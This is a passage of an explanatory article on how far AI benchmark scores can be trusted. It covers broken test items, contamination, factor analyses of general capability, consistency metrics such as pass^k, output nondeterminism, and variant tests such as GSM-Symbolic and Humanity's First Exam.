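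OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, after its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. In one, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Other tests let incomplete fixes pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks.

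Faulty grading can also make models look worse than they are. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. Scores then rose across the board, while the rankings stayed similar.

Audits like these take a lot of expert time, so Hu, Liang and colleagues (*Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) look for suspicious questions automatically. They ask each of six models every question 20 times and flag a question if weaker models do surprisingly better on it than stronger ones. Depending on the set of models, this flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, but only 4% to 8% of MATH. Flagged questions still need to be checked, and many may turn out to be fine.

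### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best result. On GPQA, the standard error of a single score is about 2.6 points. If a developer tried ten equally good versions whose errors were independent, the best score would be about four points too high on average.

A model's score also depends on the settings used in the test. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 models on 820 new questions and varied how long the models could reason. For several models, the gap in scores between the lowest and highest setting was at least as large as the gap between neighbouring model families. Most published results cover only one setting. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved the tools and raised the token limits it gave models on SWE-bench Verified, and the same models scored significantly higher.

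Leaving out awkward tasks has mattered less. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers, and calculates that omitting them could not change any model's score by more than 3.2 points.

When Epoch AI reran GPQA on the best model it had tested from each laboratory, its scores were close to those the companies had reported. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, while Mistral's figure for one of its models was almost three points lower than Epoch AI's. Differences of this size could be due to chance. But the check covers only one benchmark and can't show which other results a company did not publish. It also doesn't cover leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and in which Truong and colleagues note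 "data asymmetries".

### Gains on fresh and private tests

If inflation explained most of the rise in scores, models should do much worse on questions they could not have seen. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models problems from new mathematics competitions as soon as they came out. Changing the numbers in old problems is easier, but the method of solution stays the same. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, a school competition, but models also did extremely well on the 2025 contests. GPT-5 got 95% on AIME and 88% on the harder HMMT, compared with 84% and 67% for the top 1% of human entrants. However, GPT-5 came out several months after those contests, so contamination can't be completely ruled out there either.

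New tests also become outdated quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that MathArena has since retired many of its tests, some less than a year old, because models could solve nearly all the problems or might have been trained on them.

FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison because nearly all of its problems are private, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to many of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate results for the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and for those that Epoch AI held back. On Tiers 1 to 3, the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On Tier 4, the hardest set, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. The two differences are in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so the comparison could still have missed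 a modest amount of score inflation.

Anthropic has no such access, and its models' scores have risen even faster. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and by June Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%. Repairs to the benchmark may explain some of that rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 deleted ones, and the set now has 43. But even if Opus 4.5 had solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored under 40%.

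Keeping problems private doesn't rule out every shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The rules allow models to look up papers, and finding the right one is a useful skill, but it isn't the skill the author meant to test.

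Private tests also depend on trust. Outsiders can't check the questions, and as Truong and colleagues point out, a tester has to send them to a company's servers, where the company could record them. They recommend keeping the questions secret and publishing everything else about how the test works. Patel and colleagues kept all 820 of their questions private until they had tested the first models, then published 615 and held back 205. A later model that does unusually well on the public questions will therefore stand out.

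Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own concern about shallow learning. Developers could try to cover every common task in training, and then it might not matter whether a model can do anything very different. That would suit people whose work consists of common tasks. For less common work, a benchmark score is useful only if models that do well on the tested tasks also tend to do well on others.

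## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others. This is the best reason to read high scores as a sign of general capability, and it doesn't depend on any one benchmark being sound. Leaked questions or faulty marking could inflate a model's score on one test, but they would be unlikely to put the same models near the top in law, algebra, history and programming.

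In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, was responsible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the correlations from their cause. Researchers have replicated the correlations many times, but they still dispute whether one mental capacity causes them. Different tests might instead draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. The same dispute now applies to AI models.

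### The one-factor model

Factor analysis is a method for explaining the correlations among many measurements with a few hidden dimensions, called factors. The simplest version has only one:

x = λg + e

Here x is a model's score on a benchmark, g is the model's general ability, and λ is the benchmark's loading, which sets how strongly the score depends on g. The remainder, e, covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only this benchmark requires. Researchers rescale each benchmark's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they put g on the same scale. They assume the remainders are unrelated to g and to one another.

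Suppose a coding test and a history test both have loadings of 0.9. A model one standard deviation above average in g will tend to score 0.9 standard deviations above average on each. The two tests have nothing in common except g, so their correlation is the product of their loadings:

correlation = λ₁ × λ₂ = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If the history test had a loading of only 0.5, the correlation would be 0.45. Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers start from the correlations and work back to the loadings that best reproduce them. If every benchmark measured an unrelated ability, the correlations would all be close to zero. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the idea that benchmarks measure unrelated abilities as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

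A general factor (g) can reflect only the abilities measured by the tests used to estimate it. If those tests are all multiple-choice exams, g will include skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

### Evidence for a general factor

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied factor analysis to language models' scores on 12 tests. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but cut the sample to 591 because many were near copies of one another. Every correlation between tests was positive, with a mean of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the scores. Both figures are higher than for people, whose scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and for whom a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

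Some of that difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance. The selection was also narrow, since nine of the 12 tests used questions from MMLU, the multi-subject exam, and none tested spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four distinct abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence, but the data did not fit that structure. Instead they found the general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

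The earlier *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, but used data from only 29 models. The number of factors researchers find depends partly on the rule they use to count them.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a much larger sample of 4,395 open models. He used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared.

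Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the models' size. For each task he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted accuracy from the number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted accuracy across tasks. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but models that did better than their size predicted on one task still tended to do so on others.

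Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for model size. In his preferred analysis, which includes parameter counts, the largest factor accounts for only 41% of the shared variance. But he also converted the scores to a different scale for that analysis, to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curves. When he converted the scores and left size out, the largest factor again accounted for 41%. The new scale seems to have broken up the general factor, so the drop from 72% to 41% is not good evidence about size.

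### Why two tests of the same data disagree

Most of the models in those studies were small and open, and many are now old. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the major developers. The snapshot covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from only the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark.

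The mean correlation was 0.79. When Zhu fitted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no fall.

Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. In one, an agent has to carry out banking requests while following the bank's rules. Zhu tested in two ways whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that the academic ones miss.

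Zhu's structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it accounted for more variance than the corresponding factor usually does in random data of the same size. Counting each benchmark as one unit of variance gives a total of 12 units. The first factor accounted for 9.53, far above the 1.79 needed, while the second accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 needed. By this rule there was only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

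For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, and the improvement was too consistent to attribute to chance. Averaging the eleven scores therefore loses some useful information.

The results are compatible because the tests set very different standards. To pass the structural test, Zhu's second factor would have had to account for more than one and a half benchmarks' worth of variance, whereas the extra factors in the predictive test only had to make predictions slightly better overall. Similarly, some pupils in a class might be slightly better at languages than their average marks suggest, and others at science. Knowing which way a pupil leans would improve a guess at their French mark, even if the leanings were too slight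 to count as a separate dimension of ability.

The improvement does not show that models have a distinct ability to do paid work. The three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better than an average did. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so some of the improvement may have come from them. The advantage also reversed when Zhu predicted scores with decision trees, although that method was less accurate overall.

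### The Claude dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows more concretely what a single index leaves out. Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most. The first such sum accounted for about half the variation in the data and weighted every listed benchmark positively, so it looked like general capability.

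The next one was only borderline statistically significant. Models ranked high on it if they were good at operating a computer and working as agents but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional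 at mathematics as a result.

Claude Fable 5's FrontierMath results showed that Claude was no longer weak in mathematics. Anthropic could have trained the model specifically for mathematics or made it better at everything, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

If the deep explanation is right, robustness, common sense and steerability should all improve as models become more capable in general. Under the contingent explanation, each will improve only when developers work on it.

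Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they were not trained on and checking whether the results still follow the general dimension. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training covered.

### Progress that lifts every score

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Benchmark data similarly mix old and new models. If every laboratory improves its models on every subject each year, scores in law and algebra will correlate even if the improvements come from separate work.

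Krakauer measured how much of the general factor could come from scores rising over time, using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first dimension's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. A model that was good for its time on one benchmark was therefore still likely to be good for its time on the others.

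What remains after adjusting for release date doesn't have to come from a single ability either. Some laboratories have far more money, staff and computing power than others, so they can work on every skill at once. Their models would beat others released in the same month on nearly everything, and adjusting for date would not remove that advantage. The adjustment can also remove too much, as Zhu notes, because newer models really are better.

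Krakauer also found signs that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and in Zhu's larger and more recent sample one factor still dominates.

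### Weaknesses that every model shares

Correlations across models can't reveal a weakness that all the models have. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on an algebra test, and 62, 71, 79 and 88 on a test of everyday reasoning. The two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated. Now suppose the everyday test also included questions like the one about the cake and the bicycle, and every model lost 40 points. The scores would be 22, 31, 39 and 48, and the correlation would be exactly the same. For any constant c:

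correlation(x, y − c) = correlation(x, y)

Factor analysis does not show weaknesses that all the models share, because it rescales every benchmark to an average of 0, which discards how well the models did overall. If every model failed every question on a benchmark, its scores would have no variation and it would drop out of the analysis. The analysis also leaves out any weakness that no benchmark covers.

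The same limitation applies to human intelligence tests, but it does less harm there. An employer reading a candidate's exam results can assume the candidate knows cakes are fragile, because practically everyone does. The results only need to show how this person differs from other people. Nobody has established what every language model can be relied on to know and use, so a model can score well above others and still get something wrong that an employer wouldn't think to check.

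### Checking what a benchmark measures

A strong general factor also makes it harder to say what any particular benchmark measures. Kearns illustrates the usual checks with mathematics. Two tests of mathematical ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of something else, such as history trivia (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with history tests as with other mathematics tests, its scores may still be informative, but "mathematical ability" is probably the wrong name for what they measure.

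Current benchmarks have weak discriminant validity. In Zhu's data, the economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

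Two of the tests in Ilić and Gignac's study used different questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, yet their correlation of 0.35 was the lowest in the study. One of the two correlated at 0.68 with a test of health knowledge. The mathematics tests were short, with 51 and 41 questions, so chance would have weakened the correlation between them. But going by the study's estimates of each test's reliability, two measures of the same skill should still have correlated at about 0.8.

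Most benchmark developers don't carry out such checks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only about half of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted modest evidence, such as the use of real-world tasks. About 35% came with a comparison to other benchmarks of similar abilities, which is the first step in checking convergent validity. Most of the papers defined the ability their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

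Bean and colleagues also recommend separately testing the skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. If a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, for instance, its developers can test whether models can follow that format on easy tasks. They can then distinguish a model that can't do the benchmark task from one that gave the right answer in the wrong format.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes that researchers set out a theory of how abilities relate before they build any benchmark. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced this idea in 1955 and called such a theory a nomological network. A theory of reasoning might state that reasoning includes continuing a sequence and working through a syllogism, and that it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional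 intelligence.

Researchers would then build a benchmark for each narrow skill and combine the results into a reasoning score. If the score's correlations across many models did not match the theory, they would have to change either the benchmarks or the theory, and they could not tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because developers still have little experience validating them.

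Ilić and Gignac's study shows how hard that choice could be. The four abilities they expected came from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which Freiesleben recommends as a starting point. The data did not fit. The tests may have measured those abilities poorly, or models' abilities may be organised differently from people's. Stating a theory in advance would at least commit researchers to predictions that results could prove wrong. However, Freiesleben's checks also rely on correlations across models, so they would miss a weakness that all the models share.

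### What a general index is good for

A general index is still useful. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number that matches models' scores on the separate benchmarks well. In Zhu's predictive test, the simple average was typically off by about half a standard deviation, which is accurate enough to roughly predict a model's score on a similar benchmark it has not been tested on. Ruan and colleagues used the same regularity to forecast GPT-4's scores as an agent. An index is also less affected than a single score by leaked questions or faulty marking in any one test.

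Comparing scores is most informative for models released at about the same time. Zhu points out that a ranking of models released months apart is largely a ranking by date. Among models from the same month, the remaining differences are more relevant to a buyer's choice, and the separate benchmark scores can add to what the index shows. Zhu also suggests that anyone who launches a new benchmark should run the structural and predictive tests on it and publish the results. A benchmark that failed both would just be another measure of general progress.

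Zhu's tests all stay within one leaderboard, so they can't establish how well its scores predict performance on real jobs. A company could reasonably use an index to pick three models to try on its invoices, but it would have to run that trial to find out how often the best of them pays the wrong supplier.

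## Answering correctly every time, across repeats and rewordings

A company testing a model on its invoices can measure the model's average accuracy by running each invoice once, but it has to run each one several times to see whether the model would fail on the same invoices again. Repeated runs also let the company count success in more than one way.

### Three ways to count success

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a user can test ten candidate programs and keep one that passes. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for work such as customer service, where a right answer for one customer does not make up for a wrong answer to the next.

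Testers estimate both measures from repeated trials. If a model attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The pass^k formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The pass@k formula gives 1 minus the share in which every attempt failed. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

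Suppose a model succeeds on six of eight attempts. The eight attempts form 28 pairs. Both attempts succeed in 15 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 54%. At least one attempt succeeds in 27 of them, so pass@2 is 96%.

Calculating pass^k and pass@k directly from the observed success rate is simpler but biased. With a success rate of 75%, this shortcut gives 0.75² = 56% for pass^2 and 1 − 0.25² = 94% for pass@2. It consistently underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out, and overestimates pass^k for the same reason.

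The exact formula for pass^k gives zero whenever a model succeeds fewer than k times. With six successes in eight attempts, the exact estimate of pass^8 is 0%, while the shortcut gives 10%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which runs agents 20 times on each business task, uses the shortcut because the exact formula would barely distinguish between models on difficult tasks. Pass^k figures from two benchmarks may therefore not be comparable even if k is the same.

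### Two models that both score 96%

A predictable model might always fail the same 4% of tasks and always succeed on the rest. Its pass@1, pass^4 and pass@4 would all be 96%, because repeating a task never changes the result. An erratic model might instead have a 96% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Its pass@1 would also be 96%, but its pass^4 would be 0.96⁴, or about 85%, and its pass@4 would be 1 − 0.04⁴, or about 99.9997%.

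The erratic model is almost perfect for anyone who can check its answers, since a second or third attempt will nearly always fix a failure. Someone who can't check them can run the model three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99.5% of the time. That costs three times as much, and it only works for answers that are easy to compare, such as a total or a date. Without either precaution, a user who runs every task four times should expect about 15% of them to go wrong at least once.

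Retrying and voting don't help when a model fails the same tasks every time. Its user has to avoid those tasks, which are harder to spot because the model's answers are consistent. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) gives real examples from a benchmark about what people take in from a picture without thinking. One question shows a long run of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. A vote among the nine answers would therefore have been unanimous and wrong. Elorian picked its examples for display, so they don't show how common such errors are.

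Real models fall between the two extremes. A model's pass^k is at most its pass@1, as with the predictable model, and at least its pass@1 raised to the power k, as with the erratic one. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

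*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) shows how much newer models differ in this respect. It ran them eight times on each of its auditing tasks:

| Model | Success on one run | Success on all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally good on one run, but a user could leave nearly a fifth of the tasks to Gemini with some confidence, and none to Kimi. Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@8 of 87%. It passed 44% of the tasks on every run, 43% on only some runs, and 13% on none.

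A model can pass more tasks than another at least once but fewer on every attempt. *Bank-World* (2026) gave two models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once and a Claude Opus model passed 17, so Gemini had the higher pass@8. But Opus passed six tasks all eight times, and Gemini passed none that consistently. With only 25 tasks, Gemini's lead of two could easily be luck, but Opus's lead of six is harder to attribute to luck.

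*VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' test on scientific images, runs each of 161 tasks three times. Here too, models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, got all three attempts right on 103 tasks, or 64%.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The main source of variation is deliberate: the program that picks each token chooses partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how far it favours the likelier tokens:

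p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, T is the temperature, and p′ᵢ is the probability that the program picks that token. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. If the model gave 60% to one token and 40% to another, a temperature of 0.5 changes this to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

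A single randomly chosen token can change the rest of an answer, because the model continues from the text already there. If it picks "subtract" where "add" was slightly more probable, the rest of the solution may follow from that choice. In τ-bench, another language model plays the customer, and its messages also vary at random, so each repeat is a slightly different conversation about the same request.

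A language model's output often varies between runs even at a temperature of zero, which should make it identical every time. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such operations for every token.

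The order of the additions can change from one run to the next because a server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the work. The same prompt can then produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually makes no difference. If two tokens are almost tied, however, the change can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different text in each run. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly.

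*Bank-World* notes that pass^k predicts future success only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays the same. A fault that affects several runs at once would break that independence, and updating the model changes the setup.

A model with repeatable output may still not be robust. With greedy decoding and a fixed order of calculation, a model could give the same answer to a question a thousand times, then a different answer when someone changes a comma. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reviews published experiments which found that swapping a separator or changing upper case to lower case can drastically alter a model's output. To detect this weakness, testers need variants, which are changed versions of a question that test the same skill.

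### New names and numbers in old problems

The best-known variant test is GSM-Symbolic, from the study that produced the problem about Oliver's kiwis. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, into templates. Each template had blanks for the names and numbers, plus rules to keep the answer sensible (a whole number of kiwis, for example). They filled in each template 50 times, which gave them 50 sets of 100 problems that needed the same reasoning as the originals.

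The study tested 25 models, mostly small open ones, with greedy decoding. Google's small Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of variants than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was toward the high end of the scores on the variants, which suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. GPT-4o's score dropped negligibly from the originals to the variants.

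The researchers also made some problems longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A longer version lowers the price again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A still longer one takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces the cost to $18. Accuracy fell with every added clause, and scores varied more between sets. But the longer problems are harder, so a lower score on them is not a failure of robustness.

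Adding an irrelevant sentence, like the remark about the smaller kiwis, lowered every model's accuracy, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also did significantly worse. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting sentence generally did not help, although a few of the weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically.

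The results for changed names and numbers can't support that conclusion. A model that gets 85% of problems right on average won't get exactly 85 right in every set of 100. If every problem is equally hard, its scores on different sets will have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 16 points apart. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the expected spread somewhat smaller, but a range of 12 to 15 points is still unremarkable and adds no evidence of unreliability beyond the mistakes already reflected in the models' average scores.

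Twenty-one of the 25 models did better on the originals, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had seen them before.

Długosz and colleagues found that the originals were easier in one way. Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the new numbers in the same range as the old ones, but the variants tend to contain larger numbers. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues took the base-10 logarithm of each number written in digits and added up the results, so that each extra digit adds 1. The kiwi problem has 44 and 58, which gives 1.64 + 1.76, or 3.4. They then fitted a model of this form to the answers from 20 of the original 25 language models:

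log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + d × γ

Here a is a separate baseline for each template, since some problems are harder than others. "Variant" is 1 for a changed problem and 0 for an original, and γ is the total of the numbers in the problem. The coefficient b shows whether changed problems are harder for a language model after accounting for the size of the numbers, and d shows how much harder problems get as the numbers grow.

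Even before the researchers added γ, only eight of the 20 language models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. They retested those eight with four other prompt styles, two of which asked for a short Python function to calculate the answer. For five of the eight, the change was not significant with any of the new prompts. Allowing for larger numbers explained half of the remaining significant results.

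A real drop of a few points can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 templates. The reanalysis also left out OpenAI's models and the problems with irrelevant sentences, where the declines were much too large to be noise. The reasonable conclusion is that some small models of 2024 were worse at changed problems, for different reasons in different models, and that nearly all models of the time did badly on problems with distracting details. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that researchers who study loosely defined abilities such as reasoning need confidence intervals and hypothesis tests to go beyond anecdotes.

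*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested the frontier models of 2026 on ten versions of each of the 100 templates and describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. It concludes that these models handle elementary arithmetic robustly. It also argues that a wrong answer to an unclear instruction is little evidence about a model's ability to reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so developers may have trained later models on similar problems, but that doesn't matter to a user whose model can now do the kiwi sum.

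Variant tests have since spread well beyond arithmetic. For example, testers paraphrase the instructions they give to agents, and some remove a hidden constraint from a question so that the right answer changes.

### Humanity's First Exam

Most tests cover either repeats or variants. Kelly and colleagues combined the two in Humanity's First Exam. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question, or seed, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Seventy-nine families use images and 57 use only text, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

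To decide what to test, Kelly and colleagues collected 500 easy questions from social media, public lists of AI failures and elementary reasoning exams, and sorted them into 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new seed questions for each skill. Each seed had to be simple to explain, solvable without expert knowledge and surprising for a leading model to fail, and at least one of a panel of five models had to fail it. A total of 321 seeds met these conditions. At least three out of four human raters also had to answer each seed in the final set correctly, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

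The main score is family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers collected six answers to every prompt. Family pass@4 is more lenient and requires a model to succeed only once in four tries.

Faisal reports results for 18 models. The top five had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 at 92.4%, which leaves about ten of the 136 families incomplete. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the same measure, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

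GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@1 score of 97.8%, the share of prompts it answered correctly on a single try. If its errors had been equally likely on every prompt, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row on only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families. It did so on 92.4%, so most of its errors must be concentrated in a few families. In that respect it is closer to the predictable model than to the erratic one, and a user could learn to avoid many of its mistakes.

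Many of those mistakes are likely to involve images, since errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark. Rojas reports that misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects another 23%. Image prompts make up 58% of the benchmark, which explains some of this imbalance, but the figures imply at least twice as many wrong answers per image prompt as per text prompt.

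Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because the reasoning starts from whatever the model has extracted from the picture. If it has registered only three of the four steamless mugs, reasoning for longer won't reveal the fourth. In a text problem, all the information is in the prompt, so a model that reasons for longer can go through it again and catch a mistake.

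The 85.8% is a score on questions chosen because panel models had already failed on them, so it can't be used to estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in everyday use. Suppose someone writes 1,000 easy questions and the five models on the panel fail on 50 of them. Only those 50 qualify as seeds. A new model that misses 5% of the 50, and none of the rest, has an error rate of 0.25% on the original 1,000.

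A single error was enough for a seed question to qualify, though, and five models with four tries each had 20 chances to make one. If every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would still have had a 46% chance of being included. This helps explain how a benchmark selected for failures can have top scores of 96% to 98% on a single try.

The panel may also have affected the ranking, because it had two Google models, two Anthropic models and only one OpenAI model. If weaknesses carry over from one version of a model to the next, the questions will be slightly harder for newer Google and Anthropic models than for OpenAI's, and the two models with the highest pass@1 are both from OpenAI. With 136 families, a score of 92% also has a margin of error of four or five points, so the benchmark can separate Astra from Claude Fable 5.2 but not from a close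 rival.

Only four of the benchmark's 136 families test what Kelly and colleagues call commonsense and physical reasoning, so it provides little evidence on that subject. Its tests of repeats and variants are harder for developers to train for than GSM-Symbolic, because 432 of the benchmark's 544 prompts are private.

People also make mistakes on these questions. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, below the 97.8% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the whole benchmark. That does not make Astra more dependable than a person who is paying attention, because some of the raters' errors probably came from carelessness, and people can slow down and check their work when they know an answer matters.

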